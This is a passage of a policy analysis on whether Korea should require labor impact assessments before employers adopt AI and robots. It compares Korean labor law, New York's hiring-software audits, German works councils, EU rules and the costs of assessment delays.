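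Separating these causes would require data on individual companies. Researchers could compare companies that adopted AI with similar ones that did not, and check whether hiring of beginners changed afterward. According to Jang, Korean studies have not confirmed the expectation that companies adopting AI would shrink their workforces. However, most data on adoption come from before generative AI was common.

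### The survey of 500 firms

The government is gathering some company-level evidence through the National Information Society Agency's survey of 500 firms, but the survey covers only executives and personnel managers. The original plan also included a survey of workers, but the agency dropped it from the final design, according to 이나연 (2026), in *AI 사회적 영향 조사에 노동자 배제…정부 "거버넌스 구축"*.

The agency is due to publish the results in December 2026, but none could be found as of December 5. The proposed budget for next year's survey is 430 million won, 14 percent less than this year's. The science ministry's promised meeting on labor's involvement is also due in December, too late to change this year's questions.

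Managers are a reasonable source on how many people a company plans to hire, but a less reliable one on whether AI has made the remaining work harder. The railway's planners, for example, overestimated how much time new equipment would save its track crews. In a 2025 survey, KBS, the Korea Labor Institute and the KEF asked companies and 3,227 workers similar questions. Companies tended to think that workers understood AI well enough, while workers rated their own ability lower. Both groups ranked job transfers and re-employment first among the policies they wanted. After that, companies favored lifelong learning, and workers favored a guaranteed role in decisions about new technology.

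### What small averages mean for individual workplaces

The evidence does not show that AI has already caused mass unemployment in Korea, and the KCTU would be unwise to rest its case on that claim. But a small average effect can include large effects on some workers. If exposed workers earn 0.6 percent less on average, each of them may have lost 0.6 percent, or one in a hundred may have lost 60 percent. Gains for some workers can also cancel out losses for others in the average.

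Some case studies show large changes. Jang describes an electronics manufacturer that cut its quality inspection team from 20–30 people to two or three after introducing AI. Existing workers moved to more skilled duties, such as managing the AI and analyzing data, which required considerable training. The company's headcount might have changed little, but an assessment would have identified the affected inspection jobs and the training required.

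Call centers in the finance industry have cut staff since 2020 as automated services have spread, according to 노 and colleagues. Most of these services still follow fixed rules and do not use generative AI. They fail to resolve many calls, which then go to the remaining agents, who get longer and harder calls for the same pay.

The weak national effects make it harder to justify a detailed study of every AI purchase, because many of those studies would probably find little change in employment, but workplace assessments may still be needed in some cases. The results better support requiring an assessment only when an employer expects to cut jobs, change many people's tasks or hire fewer people. Like any rule limited to systems that threaten jobs, this would be partly circular, because the employer would have to predict the effects before assessing them.

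The best-documented change in Korea is the fall in hiring of young people, so an assessment would have to cover planned entry-level hiring as well as current staff. It would also have to cover where the company expects to find experienced workers in ten years.

Humanoid robots are not yet working in Korean car plants in large numbers, so neither these studies nor the labor ministry's planned dashboard can show how they would affect the plants. Past averages are a poor guide to how a new technology will affect a particular factory, and the company's own plans are likely to be the best evidence available.

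## Does Korean law already give workers a say?

Korean workers have some say over what happens to them when an employer adopts AI, but very little over whether the employer adopts it. Employers with 30 or more staff must consult a workplace council about new technology, though they can ignore its advice. They must also bargain with a union over transfers, hours and job security, but only once they have concrete plans for such changes. None of the main laws requires an employer to study how an AI system will affect its staff before buying it.

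### Labor-management councils

The Act on the Promotion of Workers' Participation and Cooperation is the first law that would apply to an employer planning to adopt AI. It requires a workplace with 30 or more regular employees to have a labor-management council, with three to ten members from each side. If a union represents most of the workforce, it appoints the workers' members. Otherwise, the workers elect them. The council meets every three months, and either side can call an extra meeting.

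The subjects on which the employer must consult the council include new machinery and technology, working hours, equipment for monitoring workers, and the general rules for transferring, retraining or dismissing staff for technological reasons. An employer that wants to put robots on an assembly line or cameras in train cabs should therefore raise the plan with the council. The right to be consulted does not depend on having a union, which makes it valuable to the many Korean workers without one.

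The employer does not have to follow the council's advice. The council may pass a resolution on new technology, and an employer that fails to carry it out without good reason risks a fine of up to 10 million won (about $6,800). But a resolution needs some votes from the employer's side. Only five subjects require a resolution, including welfare facilities and the basic plan for training staff. New technology is not one of them, so an employer does not need the council's approval to introduce it.

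Workers' members can ask for documents about agenda items before a meeting. The employer can refuse if the documents contain business secrets, and a plan for an unmanned factory might well contain some. The employer must also report its staffing plans at the regular meetings. If it does not, the workers' members can demand documents on those plans, and the employer faces a fine of up to 5 million won for withholding them without good reason.

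The Act's penalties cover failures such as refusing to set up a council, not holding its regular meetings or ignoring its resolutions, but none is specifically for installing a machine without consultation. The Act also sets no deadline for consultation, so an employer could consult the council about robots after ordering them. And it requires no study, so the council may have little information besides what management chooses to tell it.

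These provisions come from the 2010 English text. The National Assembly has amended the Act three times since, most recently in 2022, so details such as the fines may have changed.

Workers in the smallest firms have no right to a council. A subcontractor's employees may have a council at their own company, but the carmaker whose plant they work in decides whether to buy robots.

### Who has to bargain

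Bargaining is a stronger right than consultation because a union can strike if the talks fail, and an employer that refuses to bargain without good reason commits an unfair labor practice. Whether workers can use this right depends largely on who counts as an employer and what a dispute may be about.

The Trade Union Act used to define "employer" and "labor dispute" more narrowly. An employer was a business owner, a manager, or someone acting for the owner in matters concerning the workers. A labor dispute was a disagreement over setting terms such as wages, hours, welfare and dismissal.

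The Yellow Envelope Act widened the legal definitions of an employer and a labor dispute from March 10, 2026. A company now counts as an employer if it has real and specific control over people's working conditions, even if another firm employs them. A dispute can also concern a business decision that affects working conditions. The lawyer Kim Sang-yu considers AI adoption a typical example of such a decision, because it can replace tasks, redesign jobs and change working hours.

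The wider definition of an employer could help Hyundai's subcontracted workers if the company's software assigned their tasks or set their hours. Their case would be harder if a robot took over the work. Hyundai would then no longer need the subcontractor's service, and the workers would have to show that Hyundai controlled their conditions in some other way.

Lead companies have been slow to accept this role, as Yang Kyung-soo complained in June. The KCTU held a general strike on July 15 to demand that lead companies accept their responsibility as employers and bargain directly with these workers, according to *'N% 성과급' 파업 대상 제외했지만…노동계·경제계 모두 "불만* (박, 2026).

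### The guidance of September 3

The revised law covers business decisions that affect working conditions, but the labor ministry does not think this includes the decision to buy a robot. In February 2026 it advised that employers need not bargain over decisions such as investments, mergers and sales. Unions and employers kept arguing about new factories and about bonuses tied to profits, so the ministry issued more detailed guidance on September 3.

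An employer that is considering AI, or has even announced it, does not have to bargain while changes to working conditions are only a possibility. The duty to bargain begins when details such as a staffing plan become specific enough to make a change objectively foreseeable. The law firm Shin & Kim (법무법인 세종) sets out the ministry's examples, which treat AI the same way as a new factory or the sale of a business.

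| Business decision | No duty to bargain over | Duty to bargain over, once a staffing plan is confirmed or announced |
|---|---|---|
| New or relocated factory | Building or moving it | Transfers, changed shifts, help with commuting or moving |
| Sale or purchase of a business | The sale or purchase | Keeping staff on, avoiding layoffs, preserving existing conditions |
| AI or other new technology | Adopting it | Transfers, job security, working hours, safety measures for new ways of working |

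The duty can also begin before the staffing plan is final, once it is confirmed that the employer is drawing one up. This gives unions a reason to find out early what the personnel department is working on.

The guidance took effect immediately, but it does not bind the courts, as Lim notes. A judge could read the National Assembly's wording on business decisions literally and decide that adopting AI can itself be the subject of a labor dispute. Shin & Kim therefore advises companies not to refuse talks merely because a demand conflicts with the guidance, and to watch how the courts and the labor relations commissions rule. Under the guidance, an employer can still agree to discuss adoption, as Hyundai Motor did over the summer.

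### From three shifts to two

Kim illustrates the rule with a factory that introduces AI into production and then moves from three shifts to two. Suppose the factory runs around the clock with three eight-hour crews of 30 people each. In January the directors approve the purchase of robots that can work through the night alone. The union objects, but the company can decline to bargain over the purchase. Engineers install the robots during the summer, and in September the personnel department announces that two crews will be enough from November.

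The company now has to bargain over where the 30 people on the third crew will go, what hours the other 60 will work and how they can work safely beside the robots. But it has already paid for the robots and rebuilt the line around them. The union can still press for retraining, a slower timetable or a promise of no dismissals, and it can strike if the company refuses. Changing the plan in January, for example by buying fewer robots and keeping a small night crew, would have been much cheaper.

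The directors may well have known in January what would happen to the third crew, since companies often buy robots to lower staff costs. Some industry analysts put the annual maintenance of an Atlas robot at about 14 million won, compared with about 130 million won a year for a worker at Hyundai, according to The Korea Times' *Bill proposed to safeguard workers from AI-driven job losses*. The comparison leaves out the price of the robot, but it suggests why a company would consider staffing before ordering one. Under the guidance, though, the directors' private expectations do not create a duty to bargain, so a company can delay the talks by delaying the staffing plan.

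Employers can fairly reply that an early plan may be wrong. If the robots keep breaking down, the factory might still need all three crews, and the two sides would have spent months negotiating over transfers that never happened. A union could also use the talks to delay an investment that would not have eliminated any jobs. These are good reasons not to require full bargaining in January, but weaker reasons for telling workers nothing. An assessment could give the union the directors' estimate without requiring the company to negotiate over the purchase.

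A union might shorten the wait through the labor-management council. If the employer told the council in June that it was drafting a two-shift plan, the union could argue that this confirmed the plan and demand talks three months before the announcement. The employer might object that council members must keep secrets they learn at meetings. A labor relations commission or a court would have to decide.

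### Complaints from both sides

The FKTU called for the ministry to withdraw the guidance immediately. It argued that the ministry could not use guidance to restrict constitutional labor rights, 박 reported, although the union federation's criticism was mainly about bonuses. The next day, KCTU members protested outside the Seoul employment and labor office and accused the government of favoring the chaebol, Korea's family-controlled conglomerates. Labor complained that the guidance would give companies a pretext to avoid bargaining, 이데일리 reported.

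Employers complained that the guidance still let unions bargain over too much. The KEF accepted the exclusion of AI adoption itself, but said that disputes over transfers could excessively restrict employers' authority over personnel and management, according to Financial News' *KEF* (2026). Choi Eun-rak of the Korea Chamber of Commerce and Industry welcomed the exclusion of profit-linked bonuses, but said companies feared that a broad reading of the rule on staffing would disrupt investment and management.

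Shin & Kim suspects the guidance will only postpone disputes. A decision to build a plant or adopt AI is likely to lead to transfers or restructuring. The union can then demand talks and strike, and the company may struggle to carry out its decision. This partly answers the KCTU's complaint, because a union that can bargain over a robot's effects has some influence over how the company introduces it. But that influence comes from the threat of a strike, which is of little use to workers without a union.

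### Consent to worse conditions

Workers come closest to a veto under Article 94 of the Labor Standards Act. An employer must obtain consent before changing its rules of employment to the workers' disadvantage. These rules cover matters such as hours, leave and the calculation of wages. The consent must come from a union that represents most of the staff or, if there is none, from a majority of the staff. Unlike a council, Article 94 lets workers refuse a change in their conditions, but it does not let them refuse the technology itself.

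It is often unclear whether AI makes conditions worse. In the two-shift factory, the remaining 60 people might sleep better but lose their extra pay for night work. The OECD notes that Korean courts often treated such mixed changes as unfavorable in the past, but have recently been more reluctant to require collective consent.

It is also unclear whether the rule applies when work gets harder but the written rules stay the same. For example, the railway may not have needed to amend any rule when it cut its track crews from eight people to seven. The OECD also finds it uncertain whether consent must come before AI is in use, and whether an employee can refuse to work with it.

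Majority consent can also harm a minority. The OECD gives the example of a union that represents most workers and asks the employer to use AI first on production lines staffed mainly by non-members. An assessment that relied on the same union's approval would have the same weakness.

The uncertainty is a problem for employers too. The OECD suggests that small and medium-sized firms, which often have no legal department, may be putting off adopting AI until the law is clearer. It offers no direct evidence for this. If it is right, a clear and modest duty might discourage these firms less than the uncertainty does.

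### The AI Basic Act

Of these laws, only the AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, has a provision on assessing AI in advance. The provision covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems that may significantly affect or endanger people's lives, physical safety or fundamental rights. Hiring is one of the areas covered, along with health care, energy and transportation, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The government can add other areas by presidential decree (*Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust*, English translation published by Georgetown University's CSET).

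Under Article 35 of the AI Basic Act, a business that builds high-impact AI into its products or services "must endeavor" to assess beforehand how it could affect people's fundamental rights, according to Shin & Kim's English summary. This wording only requires businesses to try, and *South Korea's AI Basic Act puts another AI governance regulation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, likewise describes the Act as encouraging risk assessments rather than requiring them. The main incentive is commercial, since public bodies must give priority to products that have been assessed. That may matter to a company selling software to a ministry, but not to a carmaker buying robots for its own plant.

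Other duties in the Act are firmer. According to Cooley, a business must check before deployment whether its system counts as high-impact and can ask the science ministry to decide. It must also tell users in advance that a product or service uses AI and give a meaningful explanation of a high-impact system's results.

According to Shin & Kim, these duties apply to companies that develop AI and companies that provide products or services using it. They clearly cover a firm that sells software for ranking job applicants, but probably not an employer that uses the software to choose its own staff, because the employer provides no AI service to anyone else. English accounts of the Act can be misleading because they call companies that provide AI-based products or services "deployers", a term that in EU law includes employers using AI at work.

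Jang Yeo-kyung, a director at 정보인권연구소, a Korean institute for information rights, considers this the Act's biggest flaw. In *'영향받는 자'의 권리* (2026), an interview from January 5, shortly before the Act came into force, she said the Act exempts hospitals and companies that use AI themselves. She wants the law to give rights to "affected persons", such as patients whose scans an AI system reads or applicants it screens. She also wants these people and the National Human Rights Commission to take part in the assessments, because she does not think a ministry focused on industry should run them alone.

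Even if employers had to carry out these assessments, the KCTU would not get what it asked for. An assessment of fundamental rights might show that a hiring system rejects too many women or that a camera intrudes on drivers' privacy. It would not normally estimate how many inspectors a factory will need next year or how much faster the remaining staff will have to work. A union could argue that job losses affect the constitutional right to work, but Article 35 does not clearly require a business to count those losses.

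The OECD expected this gap, writing before the Act took effect that problems with AI at work would fall mainly under the Labor Standards Act and the Personal Information Protection Act. A March 2023 amendment to the Personal Information Protection Act gave people the right to refuse an automated decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and to ask for an explanation of it. A worker could use these rights to challenge an unfair automated evaluation, but only as an individual and only once the employer was using the system.

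Workers can also consent collectively to the collection of their personal data. If a union agrees, the law treats its members as having consented. Where there is no union, the employer needs the agreement of more than half the workers. The OECD doubts that consent is meaningful when employers have so much more power than workers.

### Bills in the National Assembly

In February 2026, Choi Eun-seok and ten other lawmakers from the opposition People Power Party proposed an amendment to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI. It would require the national AI strategy to address job security and help workers move into new roles. Choi's office denied that the bill was a rushed response. An aide told The Korea Times that the lawmakers had been preparing it for a long time, and that many people in the service sector were already losing their jobs to automated ordering machines.

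Choi's team first considered stronger measures, such as requiring employers that cut jobs to create new roles elsewhere, but decided that such detailed duties did not belong in a general law on AI. The bill as proposed would therefore require the government to plan but impose no duties on employers. It would add little to the industrial transformation act, which already requires the state to support workers at risk from new technology.

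The KCTU wanted more than this at the time. At a press conference on the day the aide spoke, Yang warned of "a new underclass living in extreme poverty" and demanded a labor-management agreement on robots that would cover what alternatives workers would have. The bill gives unions no role and requires no study of individual workplaces.

Still, the bill shows that concern about AI and jobs extends beyond the KCTU's usual allies, since the People Power Party is conservative. The February reports show only that the lawmakers had introduced the bill, not that the National Assembly had acted on it. Other lawmakers may have proposed stronger duties, including assessments.

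### What employers do in practice

Few Korean workers seem to have been consulted about AI. In the OECD's figures, 6.9 percent reported talks with a union or a labor-management council, and another 56.3 percent said they had taken no part in discussions about adopting AI at their workplace. Talks with unions or councils were much more common in large firms.

The council law has covered new technology for many years, and if employers routinely followed it, the figure should be considerably higher than 6.9 percent. That does not mean the other firms broke the law, since some respondents may work in firms too small to need a council, and others may not know what their council discussed. The survey predates the Yellow Envelope Act, so it cannot show whether the wider right to bargain has changed employers' behavior.

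In late 2024 the Korea Labor Institute surveyed 426 employees who used AI in manufacturing, information and communications, professional services or health care. About half agreed that their company was transparent about its use of AI, and 44 percent disagreed. The survey did not cover people who do not use AI themselves but whose work a system monitors or evaluates, and they may know less about how their company uses it.

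The OECD advises governments to consider how to better enforce existing laws before writing new ones. In Korea, labor inspectors could start by checking whether employers discuss AI systems with their councils before buying them. The National Assembly could also amend the council law to require employers to bring a written estimate of the effects on jobs, hours and monitoring to those discussions. This would be a simple form of labor impact assessment, using a body that most larger workplaces should already have. It would still leave out firms with fewer than 30 employees, and subcontracted workers would need seats on the lead company's council, which the Act does not give them.

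## Would compulsory assessments work, and what would they cost?

With compulsory assessments, workers could learn about planned job cuts months earlier, but similar rules have a poor record. Korean ministries usually assess their own policies too late to change them, and few New York employers have published the audits of hiring software that a city law requires. German workers have much stronger rights over new technology, and German factories still use many robots. None of these rules requires everything the KCTU wants, so they are better evidence of how an assessment could fail than of whether it would save jobs.

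The main cost to employers would probably be delay. If a carmaker replaced 100 workers with robots three months late, it could lose 2.9 billion won in savings or almost nothing, depending mostly on when the study started.

### The choices a law would have to make

The table sets out a light and a heavy version of each main choice. These are options for any such rule, not terms the KCTU has proposed.

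| Question | Light version | Heavy version |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers an assessment? | A plan to cut a set number of jobs | Any purchase of AI |
| Who carries it out? | The employer | A public institute, or management and workers together |
| What does it measure? | Jobs on the employer's own payroll | Also subcontractors' jobs, unfilled posts, workload, pay and monitoring |
| Who sees it? | The labor ministry, in confidence | Workers, unions and the public |
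| What follows from a bad result? | Nothing | A waiting period, or no adoption until workers agree |

An assessment requirement triggered by job cuts would be easy to avoid. If the threshold were 30 jobs, an employer could cut 29 this year and 29 the next. A requirement triggered by buying AI would be harder to avoid, but it would cover even a translation program for the export department. A two-stage rule might work better. The employer would answer a page of questions about every new system, such as whose tasks it will take over and what it records about staff, and would carry out a full study only if the answers suggested a large effect. Employers could still give misleading answers, so workers would need a way to challenge those answers.

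An outside auditor could do the assessment instead of the employer or a public institute, but the employer usually chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor would also need a method. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), a paper on AI auditing, points out that New York's rules for hiring software leave auditors to decide how to get access to the software, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it. A labor impact assessment would leave even more to judgment, because it has to estimate what would have happened without the new system. For example, a factory that is losing orders might cut 50 jobs whether or not it buys robots, but its managers could also blame the market for cuts that the robots made possible.

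Publishing the study would let outsiders check it but could reveal a company's plans to its competitors, and employers who expect publicity will write less. One solution would be to give the full study to workers' representatives, who would have to keep business secrets confidential, and give the ministry only the totals.

The consequence attached to an assessment matters most to employers. A fixed waiting period would restrict them more than a duty to file a study, but less than the permission system that ITIF opposes.

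### Korea's own employment impact assessments

The closest Korean precedent is the employment impact assessment of government policies. The National Assembly gave it a legal basis in 2009. Officials assessed six programs in 2010, including efforts to promote regional industries and attract foreign investment, and planned 15 assessments for 2011, according to the January 2011 issue of *노동리뷰*, the Korea Labor Institute's journal.

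Under Article 13 of the Framework Act on Employment Policy (2018 version), ministries and local governments must "endeavor" to analyze how their policies affect jobs and to take account of the results. The labor minister can assess a policy that has a large effect on employment, whether on their own initiative, at the request of the body responsible for it, or because it has a very large budget. The government's employment policy council can also select policies for assessment, including ones that have already ended.

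The minister must publish the results and may recommend improvements. The ministry or local government that receives a recommendation must draw up a plan, carry it out and report back, unless special circumstances prevent it. As written, these rules require stronger follow-up than many company assessments would.

Research institutes do most of the assessment work. A team of at least three people studies each topic for more than six months, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Employment "Selected 8 Tasks for Employment Impact Assessment* (2024). The eight topics chosen for 2024 included parental leave, nurses' shift patterns and training for new technologies. A typical study of support for an industry counts the current workforce, examines pay and working conditions, and estimates how employment would change under different policies.

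The labor ministry commissioned the Korea Institute of Public Administration to review this work, 이 reported in October 2026 in the Electronic Times, a Korean technology newspaper. The institute examined 278 assessments from 2013 to 2024. Researchers had made only 58 of them, or 21 percent, before the policy being assessed began, 154 while it was under way and 66 after it had ended. The share made beforehand fell from 26.5 percent in 2013–2019 to 10.3 percent in 2020–2024.

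These late assessments are legal, because the Act expressly allows assessments of current and finished policies. A study of a finished program can also improve the next one. But a late study would do little for workers facing automation, so a labor impact assessment would need a fixed deadline, such as before the employer signs a contract for the machines. "Before adoption" is too vague, because an employer could order robots in January, assess them in June and switch them on in July.

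In the review, the researchers also doubted that the assessments change policy. Ministries and local governments accept about 85 percent of the recommendations, but the researchers thought this might only reflect a legal duty to respond with a plan. They found it hard to tell whether the assessments had affected the decision to go ahead with a policy, its content or its budget. An employer could likewise respond to a labor impact assessment by promising retraining in general terms and leaving the staffing plan unchanged.

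The Korean record is probably a better guide to what would happen in companies without a union than in those with one. A union could use an employer's assessment to demand transfers or a slower schedule, whereas no organized group negotiates with a ministry over its assessment.

The review is more informative about capacity. The 278 assessments average about 23 a year, and the annual number seems to have fallen. *Announcing Analysis on Labor Market Impact of 2.2 Trillion Won Employment Support* (Moon, 2021) reports that the government approved 20 for 2021, compared with the eight for 2024. At this pace, public institutes could study a few of the largest factory projects but not every company that adopts AI. Employers would have to do most of the assessments themselves, and the ministry could check a sample.

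The studies themselves are fairly cheap. The 208 with known budgets averaged 69.29 million won, or about $47,000. A study of one factory might cost less because it covers one employer, or more because researchers would have to observe the work.

### A reporting duty that already exists

Article 33 of the same Act requires private employers to report to the public employment office when automation, new or expanded facilities, or a reduction in business changes their number of jobs by more than a threshold set by presidential decree. The office must then help people who lose their jobs find work, for example by arranging training. An employer that has already reported the dismissals under the Labor Standards Act does not have to report them again. The article was still in the April 2019 version of the Act published by the Ministry of Employment and Labor (2019).

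Korean law has long required some employers who automate to give the state information, but Article 33 requires only a report of the change in jobs. The employer does not have to study workload or monitoring, or give the report to the workers. Article 33 also covers only large changes, so it would miss a company that slowly stopped hiring beginners.

Legislators who wanted a modest labor impact assessment could build on this article. They could require the report before the employer buys the equipment, add questions about subcontracted workers and planned hiring, and have a copy sent to the labor-management council. New York's experience suggests that enforcing these rules would be harder than writing them.

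### New York City's audits of hiring software

Since July 2023, New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) has required yearly bias audits of software that employers use to screen applicants or choose staff for promotion. An independent auditor must test the software, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it is using the software. Employers face penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

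The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. If it selects 30 percent of men and 24 percent of women, the "impact ratio" for women is 24 divided by 30, or 0.8. Americans often use 0.8 as a rule of thumb for possible discrimination, but the law sets no minimum and does not require employers to stop using software that scores badly.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the law's first year, 155 student investigators looked for audits and notices from 391 employers. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices, so fewer than one employer in 20 had published an audit.

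The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because it applies only if the software replaces or "substantially assists" human judgment. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city's rules limit this to cases where the employer relies on the software alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a human decision. An employer can decide that its recruiters give the software slightly less weight than that and publish nothing. An outsider who finds no audit cannot tell whether the employer is ignoring the law or outside its scope, which is the "null compliance" of the paper's title.

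A Korean law that covered only AI with a "significant" effect on jobs would have the same problem if employers judged significance for themselves. Requiring a short statement from every employer, even those that decide they need no assessment, would at least show which employers had considered the question.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective". The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied on complaints, but 75 percent of the test calls about hiring software that the Comptroller's auditors made to the city's hotline never reached the department. The department had checked 32 published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems in the same audits. DLA Piper reports that the department agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations,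 including proper handling of complaints and, in some cases, demonstrations of the software.

The agency has since become more aggressive in general. Its new commissioner, Sam Levine, has more money and staff, according to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026). This may lead more employers to publish audits, but no one has repeated the student survey on the same scale, and the published evidence still covers the years of weak enforcement.

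More audits would not necessarily find more discrimination. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), a study of Barcelona's public employment agency, compared a simple audit with a fuller one. Women were 51.5 percent of the agency's registrants and 49.8 percent of those hired, which a New York-style audit would treat as no significant disparity. When the researchers followed people through each stage, they found five disparities. In shortlisting for full-time jobs, one sex's rate was 76 percent of the other's. The causes included the mix of vacancies, the keywords staff chose and employers' decisions, so testing the software alone would not have revealed them.

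An assessment that counted only a factory's total jobs could be similarly misleading. If a company cut 40 inspectors and hired 40 engineers, the total would not change, but most of the inspectors might be out of work.

### What German works councils can do

German law gives rights over new technology to works councils, which employees elect in workplaces with at least five staff. Unlike a Korean labor-management council, a works council has no members from management, and it can sometimes stop the employer from acting alone.

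The strength of the council's rights depends on the issue. An employer planning to introduce new equipment or AI must inform the council early enough for its suggestions to affect the plan, but does not have to follow them. If a system can monitor workers' behavior or performance, the employer needs the council's agreement. If they cannot agree, a conciliation board with a neutral chair decides. In companies with more than 20 employees, major changes such as fundamentally new working methods also require negotiations, and the board can impose a "social plan" that compensates workers for their losses.

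A German council can therefore delay a camera system but cannot usually forbid a robot merely because it replaces people. It can demand information about the robot, time to discuss it and money for the workers affected. Since 2021 the law has also treated outside expertise as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the employer has to pay for an expert. A Korean rule could copy this provision fairly easily. Without it, workers' representatives who receive a 100-page study from the company's engineers may have nobody to explain it.

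Research is mixed on whether these councils slow the adoption of technology. In the 2019 paper *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes found that German workplaces with a council had less digital technology than similar workplaces without one. But where many employees did physically demanding work, councils were associated with more digital technology. This is plausible, because those workers have a reason to welcome machines that reduce physical strain.

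Filippo Belloc, Gabriel Burdin and Fabio Landini reached a more favorable result in *Advanced Technologies and Worker Voice* (2023). In a survey of more than 20,000 workplaces in 28 European countries, those with employee representatives were more likely to use robots and data analysis software. Neither study shows that representation caused the difference. Well-run companies may be more likely both to have a council and to invest more, and managers may be more willing to buy robots where they already have a way to negotiate over them.

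The evidence on jobs is better, though it concerns robots rather than councils. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied Germany from 1994 to 2014 in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021). Robots reduced manufacturing employment, but job growth in services offset the loss. Manufacturing workers did not become more likely to lose their jobs, and many moved to a different occupation with the same employer. The lost manufacturing jobs were ones young people would otherwise have taken.

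Councils and unions may have helped to protect those existing workers, though the study does not isolate their effect. If they did, Germany's example is encouraging for the KCTU because strong workplace rights can coexist with heavy use of robots and few dismissals. It is also worrying because newcomers may be worse off, and young people's employment is already falling in Korea.

### The EU's rules and their postponement

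The European Union's AI Act includes duties to inform workers about AI and to assess it in advance, but only the duty to inform applies to most private employers. Before using a "high-risk" AI system at work, an employer must tell the affected workers and their representatives. High-risk uses include hiring, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks according to a person's behavior or traits, and monitoring performance. A robot that takes over someone's tasks is not one of these uses because it makes no decision about that person, although the Act may cover the robot's safety.

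The duty in the EU's AI Act to assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before using it applies mainly to public bodies, private providers of public services, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or to price life and health insurance. A city government that used AI to choose its staff would have to do this assessment, but a carmaker using the same software would not. The EU's Act is stricter on this point than Korea's AI Basic Act, which only asks businesses to try to assess such effects, but it does not require a study of how AI will affect factory workers' jobs.

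Nobody yet knows how well these duties work, because they have not taken effect. An amendment in force since July 27 postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI built into certain products, The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*. Korean employers can point out that even the EU, which usually regulates technology early, gave companies more time. But the postponement covered all the high-risk rules, including technical requirements for developers, so it does not show that informing workers is too costly.

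Worker representatives in Europe want more. In *Pro-worker AI*, the European Economic and Social Committee, an advisory body of employers, workers and other groups, calls for a separate EU law on negotiating over AI at work. It wants workers' representatives to receive the data protection assessments that employers already make, and wants providers to assess high-risk systems before anyone uses them. The committee's employers wrote a counter-opinion, which lost by 136 votes to 112, with 11 abstentions.

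AI providers can assess some harms better than others. The maker of a scheduling program knows what data the program collects and can test it for bias once for all customers. But the maker does not know whether a particular customer will use the time saved to dismiss staff, so the employer has to assess the effect on jobs.

### Two models written by unions

Britain's national union federation, the Trades Union Congress (TUC), published a draft AI bill in April 2024 that is a fuller legal text than anything available from the KCTU. The bill would require employers to carry out a "Workplace AI Risk Assessment" before using AI for high-risk decisions about workers, consult workers and unions, and keep a register of the AI systems used for such decisions. Workers could ask for an explanation of a decision and have a person reconsider it. Parliament has not enacted the bill, so it has not been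 tested in practice.

The TUC's bill is a useful example for Korea of how to define coverage. Its duty applies to decisions about workers, so it covers software that ranks applicants or recommends dismissals but not translation programs. But like the EU's rules, it fits poorly with the dispute over Atlas, because managers usually decide to replace a worker with a robot without using AI to make the decision. A Korean law modeled on the bill would need to extend the duty to systems that take over people's work.

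AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a set of principles from the main American union federation, goes further by calling for labor and management to negotiate the adoption of new technology. The federation also wants retraining, income support, advance notice of cuts in jobs or job functions, and tests of AI systems "before and during use". Tests during use would catch harms that only appear later, such as the Korean parcel workers' extra sorting. The principles are less detailed, though, and do not specify how long the notice should be or who would run the tests.

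The TUC and AFL-CIO documents both treat an assessment as one right among several. The TUC combines it with consultation and the right to challenge decisions, and the AFL-CIO combines it with bargaining and income support. New York's law gives candidates a notice and a published score but little power to act on them, which may be one reason its audits have had little visible effect.

### The cost of a three-month delay

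Suppose a carmaker wants to replace 100 workers with 100 Atlas robots, and a new law makes it wait three months for an assessment. Unnamed analysts cited in The Korea Times estimate that a robot costs 14 million won a year to maintain and a worker costs 130 million. On those figures, each replacement would save 116 million won a year, and 100 would save 11.6 billion. A three-month delay would cost the company a quarter of that, 2.9 billion won (about $2 million).

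This figure leaves out the price of the robots and depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row of the table changes one assumption in the original example. The robot's price, the subcontracted worker's cost and the number of workers leaving the payroll are invented for illustration.

| Assumption | Savings lost |
|---|---|
| Original example | 2.9 billion won |
| The assessment takes six months | 5.8 billion won |
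| One robot does the work of two people | 3.1 billion won |
| Two robots are needed for each person | 2.6 billion won |
| Each robot costs 200 million won and lasts five years | 1.9 billion won |
| The workers are subcontracted and cost 70 million won a year each | 1.4 billion won |
| Only 20 of the 100 workers leave the payroll at first | 0.3 billion won |
| The company finishes the assessment before the robots arrive | 0 |

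The number of robots per worker matters little if the company pays only for upkeep, which is cheap compared with wages, but it matters much more if the company also has to pay for the robots. If each robot costs 40 million won a year in addition to upkeep, and the company needs two for each worker, the three-month loss falls to about 0.6 billion won. The loss could be larger if robots working nearly 24 hours a day let the factory produce more, because the company would also lose the profit on any extra cars it could have sold.

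Whether the workers leave the payroll matters more. Hyundai's August deal suggests that large carmakers with strong unions will shrink their workforces mainly through retirement. If 20 of the 100 workers leave and the company reassigns the other 80, it saves little at first unless it would otherwise have hired people for those tasks. The loss would also be smaller if the robots replaced subcontracted workers, who Park Sang-man thinks will probably be replaced first.

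The table may also overstate the loss because it treats delayed savings as lost forever. If the robots last five years from the day they start, the company still gets five years of savings, only three months later. With robots at 200 million won each and an interest rate of 5 percent, that delay costs about 0.4 billion won. The higher figures are more realistic if the company expects to keep replacing the robots as they wear out, or if a competitor would win customers during the delay.

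The study is cheap by comparison. In the original example, the company saves about 32 million won a day from its robots, so a study at the average price of an employment impact assessment would cost as much as two days of delay. Employers therefore have more reason to worry about how long an assessment takes than about its price. For a small firm buying one robot, however, a 69-million-won study would use up more than seven months of the robot's savings.

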